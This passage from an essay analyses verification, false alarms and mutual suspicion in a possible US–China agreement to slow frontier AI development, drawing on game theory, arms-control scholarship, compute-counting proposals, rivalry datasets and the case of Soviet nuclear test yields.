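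Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they raise one. Suppose the stricter check wrongly flags only 1 percent of compliers but catches only 50 percent of cheats. The probability that an alarm indicates cheating is then 0.85, and a complier's risk of a false alarm over ten years falls below 10 percent. But when there is no alarm, the probability of cheating is 0.053, more than twice as high as before. These probabilities alone cannot determine which check is better, since that depends on whether a false alarm or a missed violation would do more harm. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists how certain a verifier must be among the political choices in designing an AI agreement.

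### Responding to an alarm

A government will ruin a good agreement if it retaliates after every alarm, but it gives its rival no reason to comply if it ignores them all. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), the political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke treated arms decisions as a form of bargaining in which each side tries to influence a rival that sees its actions only imperfectly.

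Imperfect observation can lead rivals to retaliate against each other even when both intended to comply. Suppose A and B both follow tit for tat, each doing what the other appeared to do the year before. Both comply, but a false alarm makes A think that B has cheated, so A races the next year. B sees this and races the year after, by which time A has returned to restraint because B seemed to be complying. They keep taking turns racing until another error happens to interrupt the pattern, and each can truthfully say that it was only responding to the other.

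Waiting for a second alarm would prevent most of these quarrels. With the error rates in the first example, the probability that a rival is cheating is 0.88 after two alarms in a row, and a complier has only an 8 percent chance of suffering two in a row in ten years. But waiting also gives a real cheat at least another year, and it works only if the errors are independent. If analysts use a wrong formula, as Americans did when they estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests, the same false alarm can recur every year, and the second provides no new evidence of cheating.

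The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) that retaliation can be necessary even when everyone knows that nobody has cheated. In their model, the members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each member sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that somebody has secretly produced more or that customers are buying less. Whenever the price falls below a set level, all the members produce freely for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

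The rule makes cheating unprofitable, so nobody cheats, and every price war in the model results from a fall in demand. The members know this, but they have to fight the price war anyway, because if they didn't respond to low prices, each would gain by cheating the next time. Porter tested the idea on a cartel of American railways that set the price of carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, and found that it switched between cooperation and price wars.

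This is the closest model for AI companies that agree to slow down, since they too would have to judge each other's restraint from unreliable signs. Suppose two companies each earn 10 points a year if both pace themselves and 4 if both race. A company that secretly races for a year while the other holds back earns 15. A joint auditor raises an alarm with probability 0.1 if both comply and 0.8 if one cheats, and each company values a point next year at 0.9 points today. If every alarm leads to one year of open racing, a company that cheats gains 5 points but can expect to lose only about 3.5 from the extra risk of retaliation. If every alarm leads to two years of racing, the expected loss rises to about 6.1 points, so both companies comply.

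False alarms still occur, on average once in every ten years of restraint, and after each one two honest companies race for two years. They therefore spend a sixth of their time racing and average 9 points a year, slightly less than they would with a perfect auditor and far more than the 4 they would earn with no agreement. Harsher rules would waste more. If the companies raced forever after the first alarm, their agreement would last ten years on average even though neither had broken it. Even that threat would not deter a company that could gain more than about 20 points by cheating secretly for one year.

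AI differs from a grain cartel in two ways that make an agreement harder to sustain. First, a market price is public, so all cartel members know when a price war is due. An AI company or government would often act on private intelligence, and a rival that had not seen the same evidence would mistake the punishment for an unprovoked breach. A joint auditor would solve this by giving both sides the same result, but the White House Accord does not provide for one. Second, the model assumes that the contest continues after every act of cheating. If a secret lead could decide the AI race for good, the threat to race later would not deter cheating.

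Governments might also have to permit the arrangement, because companies that agree to hold back a product risk breaking the laws against cartels. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in his proposal for slowing AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

### Why an honest party may refuse inspection

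A better check reduces both kinds of error, but rivals who want an agreement often refuse the access it requires. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this refusal as a conflict between transparency and security. A deal must let the monitoring side see enough to detect cheating, without exposing weaknesses that would endanger the side being inspected. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack the base. If the access needed to reassure one side would put the other in danger, they will not reach a deal, even if both want one. Earlier researchers, including Downs and Rocke, looked for the best way to design verification but took its imperfection for granted, and so missed this reason why it is imperfect.

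Their model has two states, one that may arm and one that watches. In each period, arming has a chance λ of success. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. The cost of trying is k, and G is what the arming state would gain by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. S is the total benefit that the two states get from keeping the deal, and δ is the value of a point next period compared with one today. When the watcher has only its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible if

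δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward for compliance that a cheat would risk losing. If λ is 0.2, G is 20, k is 1 and δ is 0.9, the temptation is 2.6. If the watcher detects 30 percent of failed attempts, the deal must be worth at least 6.6 points in total to hold. If it detects 80 percent, 3.4 points are enough. Better satellites can therefore make an agreement possible without any change in what either side wants.

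Two assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's model are too optimistic for AI. The model allows for missed violations but not false alarms, so an honest state never has to explain itself. It also assumes that everyone learns immediately when a state has succeeded in arming. But a developer can finish an AI model for internal use without telling anyone, which gives a cheating state longer to benefit from its advantage and weakens the threat of punishment.

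The historical evidence for the trade-off is strong. Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the wars for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, and France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each navy could count using its own spies. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

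These cases are another reason to infer little from a refusal of inspection. Politics can sometimes ease the constraint. According to New Books Network's summary of her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between enemies possible by creating uncertainty about what they will do next.

### The "dead zone" for arms control

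The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It does so by distinguishability, meaning how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart, and by integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is widely used, an inspector looking for one forbidden use will also see many unrelated activities.

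| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles. States can verify limits in many ways, including from a distance. | Warships and aircraft. States can rely on their own intelligence and on inspections confined to certain places. |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, because inspectors learn little about anything else. | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology. States need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. |

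Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in it, including the anti-satellite weapons that the superpowers tried to limit during the Cold War. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal.

Distinguishability depends on what a technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. All four make military AI hard to tell from civilian AI. Converting a civilian model to military use, for example, may take little more than further training. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe estimate that AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian drones and similar systems to military use from months to hours.

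They therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. But to verify limits on a general-purpose AI model, an inspector would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it, which could expose both military plans and a leading company's business.

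One proposed alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or keep auditable records, and could refuse to supply countries that did not comply. States have created a visible difference by choice before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles had launch sites similar to those of the countries' space rockets. By the 1970s, both countries had put their missiles in remote underground silos for protection and kept their space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart by satellite.

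Vaynman and Volpe expect that companies would join for commercial reasons, as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when they risked losing up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. They add the conditions that cheating must bring only a small, short-lived advantage and that reaching AGI first must not let any state eliminate its rivals. They also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because companies lead the field. Such visibility looks doubtful when companies keep some of their best models in-house.

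The cartel would also do little to slow AI down. A watermark can show that a declared system is military, but it does not limit how capable a company's next general model will be. The dead zone argument applies less directly to an agreement on pacing. If two governments limit all large training runs, inspectors have to tell training from other uses of the same computers, and research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, but they need not tell military runs from civilian ones. These distinctions are also hard to draw, but drawing them exposes fewer military secrets to inspectors.

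### What outsiders can count

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count, but even an accurate count would leave room for suspicion. If a country owns ten million advanced chips and its rival can count them to within 1 percent, up to 100,000 could be unaccounted for.

A known site's electricity use limits how much computing it can do. An Nvidia H100 chip and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt data centre can run about 70,000 of them. Outside observers can estimate this limit, but they cannot determine the purpose of a training run, the quality of the algorithms or how fast the owner's models are improving.

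In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI, an American organisation, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The draft shows how much an agreement could rely on quantities that outsiders can count, and where counting is not enough.

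The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Anyone could carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. This upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that limit.

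Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule would make a large hidden training run impractically slow.

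The 100-megawatt data centre shows why counting chips is not enough. At the same efficiency, its 70,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in about eight hours. A satellite or electricity meter would be unlikely to distinguish those eight hours from weeks of permitted work. Scher and colleagues therefore propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, then moving to tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are being used.

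Better algorithms are a harder problem because they let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. If training became three times as efficient every year, then two years from now a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The treaty would therefore ban some research as well. But a new algorithm may start as an idea in one researcher's head, and finding it is more like detective work than counting. The paper proposing the treaty acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for the plan does not yet exist. According to the paper, the plan would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but could become less effective as AI improves.

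### Sending inspectors into the laboratories

A more recent proposal would let inspectors see the research itself. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, calls this "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and could also question employees and examine the hardware.

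Many companies already keep detailed records of their experiments, so the inspectors would need little new technology. They could look at the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each is for. They could test a model before and after further training to see how much it had improved, and check whether that training taught it to write code, diagnose illness or resist misuse. Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data would help show whether a country had large undeclared sites.

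On-site access would help with false alarms in particular. Suppose a company runs 100,000 computing jobs a year and the inspectors' software wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 100 false leads. An inspector in the building can clear up most of them by asking an engineer, while an analyst abroad with the same evidence might have to report all 100 as possible violations.

The obvious objection is that no company or government would accept so much exposure. The commentary replies that states can already steal most of what the inspectors would see, through hackers, bribed employees and staff who change jobs. This reply is partly persuasive. A spy who steals one training method ends its secrecy without proving to anyone that no other project exists, so inspection could add reassurance even where secrecy is poor. But Coe and Vaynman's argument covers more than trade secrets, since an inspector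 might also learn how the armed forces use the company's models. A government may also tolerate some theft and still refuse to hand over the rest.

Readers of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong objected that a classified site would not be open to inspectors, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its chips were doing research or running finished models. One reply was that outsiders would not need to know, because a government's refusal to show what a large number of chips were doing would be enough to justify pressure or even sabotage, as when a government bars inspectors from a nuclear enrichment plant.

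That reply is the weakest part of the case for inspections. A government can obstruct inspectors without having the weapons they are looking for, as Iraq did. A rule that punishes every refusal would deter some cheats, but it would also make an honest government's caution grounds for an attack. The rule would be less dangerous if the agreement let a state prove some facts without opening the site. The Oxford report on verification examines such methods, including confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it and can produce evidence of which program is running. The commentary accepts that these tools cannot yet withstand a determined state, which is why it relies on people.

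The 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026 are less confident that the world is ready. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, and asks the American government to support an international effort to build them. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because even human inspectors, who need no new technology, need agreed rules, training and access. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures, so that they are available if the two governments want them.

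### Objections from the Council on Foreign Relations

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a more pessimistic view two months before the case for inspections appeared. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists five obstacles to AI arms control, four of which Anthropic had described in a report that June. The views are Goldstein's own, as the Council takes no positions.

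One obstacle is that the verification arrangements for nuclear missiles took decades to build, and there may not be that much time for AI. Supporters of inspection can reply that the companies' own records already exist, but this does not shorten the negotiations. The most serious of the five obstacles is that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, while the incentive to cheat is enormous because the party that continues may take the lead. Tracking chips makes a big hidden project harder to build, but it does not reduce the reward for cheating.

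Goldstein also pointed out that an agreement would have to cover every capable developer worldwide and would need the cooperation of the companies that design and make chips. Supporters of verification see the chip industry as an advantage because a few suppliers are easier to monitor than thousands of customers. They are probably right about new chips, but less so about chips already spread around the world.

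Goldstein's last obstacle, which Anthropic's report did not mention, is China. He doubted that Beijing would join a global pause and thought its interest in safeguards was largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. China's agreement to an AI dialogue in September does little to settle whether it would accept limits or inspectors.

### Amodei's ladder and the speed limit

Dario Amodei proposes that the United States and China start with narrow agreements that are easier to keep, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A more ambitious step would be a common "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to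 verify.

The order fits Green and Porter's model. Neither government gains much by helping terrorists make a virus, so even a poor check may be enough to sustain a ban. Testing before release is fairly easy to confirm for public models, but a testing requirement of this kind doesn't cover internal ones. A speed limit is tempting to break and hard to check, because the party that ignores it might gain a decisive lead and outsiders would see almost nothing.

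Amodei also argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. A bigger lead would make a missed violation less dangerous for the Americans. But it could make Beijing less willing to negotiate, because officials there might conclude that the limits were meant to keep China behind.

Anthropic is applying a version of the speed limit to itself and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but fairly detailed account of the plan, reports that Anthropic's rule exempts safety work and that a qualified agency could extend the wait under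 the proposed law.

A required waiting period limits how often new generations of models can appear, but not how much each one improves. Suppose a company builds a new generation every four months, each with the help of the last. If no other work could fill the gap, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations per year by about 10 percent, and a 90-day wait by about 43 percent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models and human researchers would keep working. A company could also comply with the wait and still speed up if each new model brought a larger improvement than the one before.

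An evaluator with access to a company's records could check the wait by comparing the date a model finished training with the date researchers first used it. The rules would have to define when training is finished, which models count as frontier models and where safety work ends. Disputes over these definitions could cause false alarms between companies that both believed they were complying. An outside observer could check almost nothing, because a data centre would use about the same power before, during and after the wait.

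Compliance with a limit on the rate of improvement would be harder to measure, even from inside. Goldstein reports Anthropic's own figures that AI writes 80 percent of its code and that a typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. These figures reflect how much AI contributes to the work, but more code does not necessarily make a better model. A more direct measure is the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete on their own, which Anthropic says has been doubling about every four months.

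Suppose an agreement allowed the length of tasks that AI models can handle to double every four months, but a rival's models doubled theirs every three. After two months, the rival's models could handle tasks only 12 percent longer than the agreement permitted, and tests of task length are rarely precise enough to detect such a difference. After a year, the tasks would be twice as long as allowed. Anyone who could test the models would then see the violation, but the rival would have had a year to use them.

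Suspicion could do damage well before then. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese company had skipped a 90-day wait, they would think a quarter to half of that lead was gone.

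## Statistical studies: whether rivalries end when states sign agreements

Political scientists have used records of rivalries going back two centuries to test whether hostility between states fades after they sign an agreement. They find that agreements are correlated with the end of rivalries. There is less evidence on whether suspicion fades, because most of the records cover disputes and wars rather than what governments believed about each other.

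### How researchers measure a rivalry

One approach identifies rivalries by counting militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Diehl and Goertz (2000), in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 this way. Most were short, and only 63 were enduring, with at least six disputes over at least 20 years. Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, extended the records to 2001, explained more fully how a pair's disputes must be connected to form one rivalry, and listed 290 rivalries. In such data, a rivalry counts as over when the two states have gone a long time, usually at least ten years, without a new dispute.

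Counting disputes leaves out rivals that fear each other but never fight. Thompson (1995) therefore argued that researchers should identify rivalries by what decision-makers perceive. His 2001 list has 173 rivalries since 1816. He included a pair only if there was historical evidence that the two governments saw each other as competitors, threats and enemies. This criterion is much closer to a measure of suspicion than a count of disputes is, but it does not show whether the suspicion was correct. The list could include a rivalry in which a government rightly fears a hidden weapons programme and one in which the feared programme does not exist. Leaders may also exaggerate a threat to win votes, or play it down during negotiations.

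Bennett (1996), in *Security, Bargaining, and the End of Interstate Rivalry*, uses a third definition, in which a rivalry ends when the two states settle their main differences and stop threatening each other militarily. The three definitions can give the same rivalry different end dates, for example if two states have their last armed clash in 1980, sign a border treaty in 1985 and see each other as threats until 1995.

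| Definition | What has to happen | End of the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Militarised disputes stop | 1980 |
| Bennett | The states settle their differences and stop making military threats | 1985 |
| Thompson | Leaders stop seeing each other as threatening competitors | 1995 |

If rivalry is measured by counting disputes, the treaty came too late to have ended it. By Thompson's definition, suspicion lasted for ten years after the treaty. Bennett counts a rivalry as over only if there has been a settlement, so his data cannot show whether a settlement is enough to remove suspicion.

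Researchers disagree about which states were rivals, as well as about dates. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, compared six lists of rivalries and found that only 23 rivalries appeared in all of them. A result based on one list may therefore not hold for another. Still, the perception-based list identifies dangerous relationships. The book's chapter *Defining and Identifying Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (2008) reports that rivals of this kind fought on opposite sides in 58 of 75 wars.

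### What brings rivalries to an end

Bennett (1996) studied rivalries between 1816 and 1988 and found that they were more likely to end when the states faced military threats from elsewhere and when the issues dividing them mattered less. Neither the balance of power between the rivals nor whether they had fought a war made a difference. The result about outside threats gives some support to the hope that common dangers will bring Washington and Beijing together, although the threats in the study came from other states' armed forces, and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus may not have the same effect. The result about issues is less encouraging, since both governments regard leadership in AI as extremely important.

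Bennett added domestic politics in *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration* (1998), which covers 63 enduring rivalries. He used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a rivalry will end in the next year if it has lasted until now. In his version, the Weibull model, this chance is proportional to *t* raised to the power *p* − 1, where *t* is the rivalry's age and *p* is estimated from the data. If *p* is 2, a rivalry is twice as likely to end in its 20th year as in its 10th. If *p* is 0.5, it is half as likely to end in its 40th year as in its 10th, as one would expect if hostility hardened with age.

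Hazard models can also use ongoing rivalries, as long as the researcher marks them as unfinished. The data file *tss_rivalries*, which contains a later version of Thompson's list, gives 2020 as the last year of every rivalry that was continuing then. A researcher who took those dates literally would wrongly conclude that all of these rivalries ended that year.

The 1998 study found that the importance of the disputed issues and domestic politics, including democracy and changes of regime, affected how long rivalries lasted. The finding about domestic politics fits Vaynman's argument that political upheaval can make arms control possible between enemies. It also makes the effect of treaties harder to isolate. If a new government both signs a treaty and abandons its predecessor's hostility, researchers may credit the treaty with a change that would have happened without it.

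Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl found in *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (1995) that political shocks, such as world wars, civil wars and shifts in the distribution of power, were a modest necessary condition for enduring rivalries to begin and end. Rivalries rarely ended without a shock around the same time, but many shocks did not end them.

*How Rivalries End* (Ganguly, Rasler and Thompson, 2013) examines 32 attempts at de-escalation in ten rivalries, including those between Egypt and Israel and between the two Koreas, to explain why some shocks lead to peace. In the successful cases, a shock disrupted settled policy, leaders revised their view of how threatening the rival was, the other side responded to conciliatory moves, and both sides kept up the effort. An agreement can be part of this process but does not replace the change in expectations.

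If one attempt had ended each of the ten rivalries, the other 22 of the 32 attempts, or 69 percent, would still have failed. The true figure is higher, because the Korean rivalry continues. This is not the failure rate of treaties, because not every attempt produced a signed agreement. But it suggests that an early round of talks, such as the current US–China dialogue on AI, is unlikely to end a rivalry by itself.

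### Border treaties

Border treaties provide the best statistical evidence that formal settlements help. In *Clearing the Hurdle*, Owsiak and Rider (2013) studied rivalries between 1816 and 2001 and found that they tended to end sooner after the states signed a border agreement. Rivalries that continued after an agreement had fewer, shorter and less severe conflicts.

Owsiak and Rider treat a signed border agreement as evidence that the states have overcome a commitment problem. A state that gains a valuable piece of land could use it to demand more later, so its neighbour hesitates to concede it even when both would prefer to settle. *A Theory of Borders and Rivalry Termination* (Rider and Owsiak 2021) argues that states first use the rivalry to consolidate their power, so that neither will have much reason to revise the eventual agreement. On this account, states sign late, after they have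 done much of the work of making peace.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Borders and Rivalry Termination*, a companion chapter, finds that the method of settlement also matters. Negotiation and mediation generally help neighbours settle a border, but not when the disputed land contains "power endowments", features that would strengthen the state that controls them. Legal methods generally help whether or not the land has such features.

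Advanced AI resembles a power endowment, because falling behind today could weaken a state's position in every later negotiation. If the comparison holds, ordinary bargaining over AI limits will be difficult, and there is no court or arbitrator whose ruling both Washington and Beijing would obviously accept. AI is also harder to settle by treaty than a border, which stays where the treaty puts it, because the capability gap between two countries can change within months. That gap is also much harder to observe than soldiers crossing a border.

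### Rivalries that fade and rivalries that return

Rivalries can resume after they end. In Thompson's data, the rivalry between the United States and China ran from 1949 to 1972, the year President Nixon visited Beijing, and resumed in 1996, the year of a crisis over Taiwan. The 1972 communiqué did not settle the two governments' differences over the island. Both feared the Soviet Union more than each other, which fits Bennett's finding about outside threats, and that shared fear ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

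The American rivalry with Moscow also came back. Colaresi and colleagues write that the Cold War ended for the United States when the Soviet Union no longer seemed particularly competitive or threatening. In 2010 the United States and Russia signed a further treaty limiting nuclear weapons, New START. Yet *Closing the Gap between Threat and Rival* (2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal, names Russia as one of America's three current rivals, with China and Iran. In both of these cases, which are the most like the present one, the United States faced a nuclear-armed rival again after years of better relations. Two cases are too few to show how often rivalries return in general.

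Some researchers avoid choosing a single end date for a rivalry by measuring how hostile or friendly the relationship is. Diehl's article *Thinking about Peace* describes a scale of five levels: severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace, warm peace and security community. States in a negative peace are no longer enemies but are not close friends, while members of a security community no longer consider war with each other possible. Researchers place a pair of states on the scale by looking at their war plans, conflicts, diplomacy, communication and joint institutions. War plans are especially useful evidence of suspicion, because a government may keep preparing to fight a neighbour long after fighting ends.

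Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021) used a revised version of this scale for 1900–2015 in *Peace Data* and found a movement away from rivalries and towards security communities. Goertz, Diehl and Alexandru Balas had earlier offered an explanation in *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016). According to Flaherty's *New Book Moves Beyond Defining Peace as the Absence of War*, they credit post-1945 norms against using force to take territory, which had been by far the greatest source of wars between states. The finding shows that deep hostility can fade, but the explanation applies poorly to AI because no comparable norm limits how much computing power governments may build or how large a lead they may seek.

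The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023) also used the scale in a monthly barometer, which combines rivalry with militarised confrontations to score 2,631 pairs of states from 0 to 1,000 for the years 1900 to 2015. Monthly scores can show whether tension fell before or after states signed an agreement, which yearly data may not show. But the scores measure conflict, so two states that kept the peace while wrongly suspecting each other of secret programmes could score low.

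### Which terms make a ceasefire last

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, asked more narrowly whether the content of a ceasefire agreement affects how long the peace lasts. She found that stronger agreements made peace more durable. She controlled for how decisive the victory was, the war's toll and the relative strength of the two sides, all of which affect the odds of another war whatever the parties sign.

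Four measures in particular affected how long peace lasted. Demilitarised zones keep the armies apart and make any soldier inside the zone a visible violation. Peacekeepers provide an outside presence. Explicit guarantees from other states give a potential attacker more to lose, and joint commissions give the parties somewhere to resolve disputes. Like Kydd in his account of reassurance, Fortna emphasises terms that reduce uncertainty about intentions, but she also includes changing incentives and managing accidents.

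If better terms cut the yearly chance of renewed war from 10 to 5 percent, the share of ceasefires that survive ten years would rise from 35 to 60 percent. A study of durability can therefore find a large benefit from measures that lower the risk only slightly in any one year.

Joint commissions seem the easiest of these measures to copy for AI. A permanent US–China body could examine a suspicious data centre or an unexplained incident before either government retaliated. The nearest equivalent to a demilitarised zone is Scher and colleagues' proposed limit on unmonitored chips, since any large hidden cluster would be a breach regardless of its use. Third-party guarantees are much less promising, because no outside state could force the US or China to comply.

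Fortna measured whether war resumed, and peace can last without trust. The two Koreas have avoided another full-scale war since the 1953 armistice created a demilitarised zone between them, but each still treats the other as an enemy.

### Why states that sign differ from states that don't

States choose whether and when to sign, so a simple comparison of signers with non-signers can mislead. Suppose there are 100 rivalries. In 50 of them relations are already improving, and half of these will end within ten years. The other 50 are bitter, and only 10 percent will end in that time. Suppose also that signing has no effect.

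| Who signs | Signers' rivalries that end | Non-signers' rivalries that end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of improving pairs and 20% of bitter pairs | 40% | 23% |
| 20% of improving pairs and 60% of bitter pairs | 20% | 37% |

A useless agreement looks very effective in the top row because states on good terms find it easier to sign. It looks harmful in the bottom row because the states with the worst relations most need one. Both kinds of selection probably occur in real data, and a researcher who sees only signatures and outcomes cannot tell them apart.

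Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues (2010), in *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, define confidence-building measures as reciprocal steps that reduce the potential for military surprise. They expect need to have a considerable effect on whether states agree to such measures, and argue that rivals have more reason to do so than other states. They found 303 such agreements and organisations between 1945 and 2006 that included members of 125 rivalries from Thompson's list.

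They ranked the agreements on a five-point scale of expected effectiveness. Level 1 is a single exchange of information, level 2 a single promise of restraint, level 3 regular exchanges of information, level 4 regular restraints with verification, and level 5 joint defence or foreign policy. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is at level 3, and Argentina and Brazil's 1991 agreement on peaceful nuclear energy is at level 4. The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel would be at level 3 if the two governments put them into a treaty. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would not count, because it is oral.

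The ranking is based on the theory of costly signals and does not measure what the agreements achieved. Bernauer and colleagues also counted each treaty from the date it was signed, whether or not the parties complied, and usually did not record withdrawals. Their data can show how many commitments two rivals have made, but a high number could mean that they trust each other or badly need reassurance.

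Fortna's controls deal with part of the selection problem. She considered the rival hypothesis that agreements only reflect how likely war already was, and rejected it because the terms still mattered after she controlled for that likelihood. But controls work only for differences that researchers can measure. If leaders who have privately decided to make peace also negotiate better terms, some of the apparent benefit of the terms is due to that decision. The evidence that agreements help is therefore good but not conclusive, and it is stronger for preventing war than for correcting false beliefs.

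### Arms races within rivalries

Studies of arms races are more closely related to weapons programmes, but their results have depended heavily on the measures researchers used. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) found that 23 of 28 disputes between major powers during arms races led to war, compared with 3 of 71 without an arms race. Paul Diehl (1983) used a different measure and found a much weaker link between arms races and war.

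| | Disputes during an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 82% | 4% |
| Diehl | 23% (3 of 13) | 12% (9 of 73) |

The difference in Diehl's figures could easily be due to chance. The two studies' results differ partly because Wallace counted each pair of states in a large war separately, so the world wars supplied many of his cases. Susan Sample (1997) compared several measures and sets of disputes and concluded that arms races make escalation more likely, though by much less than Wallace found.

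Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) added rivalry to the analysis in *Just Part of the Game?* and found that arms races are linked to war mainly in long-standing rivalries. The same increase in weapons may therefore be much more dangerous between old enemies than between states with no history of conflict. This fits the theory that governments interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe, but the data do not show what the governments believed about each other's weapons.

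Two countries can also expand their armed forces at the same time without racing each other. Because some military spending is routine even between rivals, Nioutsikos's study of Greece and Turkey uses levels of rivalry to identify the mutual build-ups most likely to result from an arms race. Racing is even harder to identify in AI, because American and Chinese companies would be buying chips and building data centres to serve paying customers even if their governments were on excellent terms. A rise in spending after an agreement is therefore weak evidence that either side has resumed racing.

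## Case histories: suspicions that proved wrong

Case histories can fill some gaps in the statistics on rivalries. In a few disputes, later measurements, searches or visits showed what the suspected government had, so we can compare its rival's beliefs with the facts.

### Soviet nuclear tests, 1974–1990

President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

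The United States judged Soviet tests mainly by P waves, the pressure waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. Seismologists averaged the readings of many distant stations into a magnitude, written mb, and then converted the magnitude into a yield. For the conversion they needed explosions of known size, and most of those were American tests in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions:

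log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × mb − 4.95

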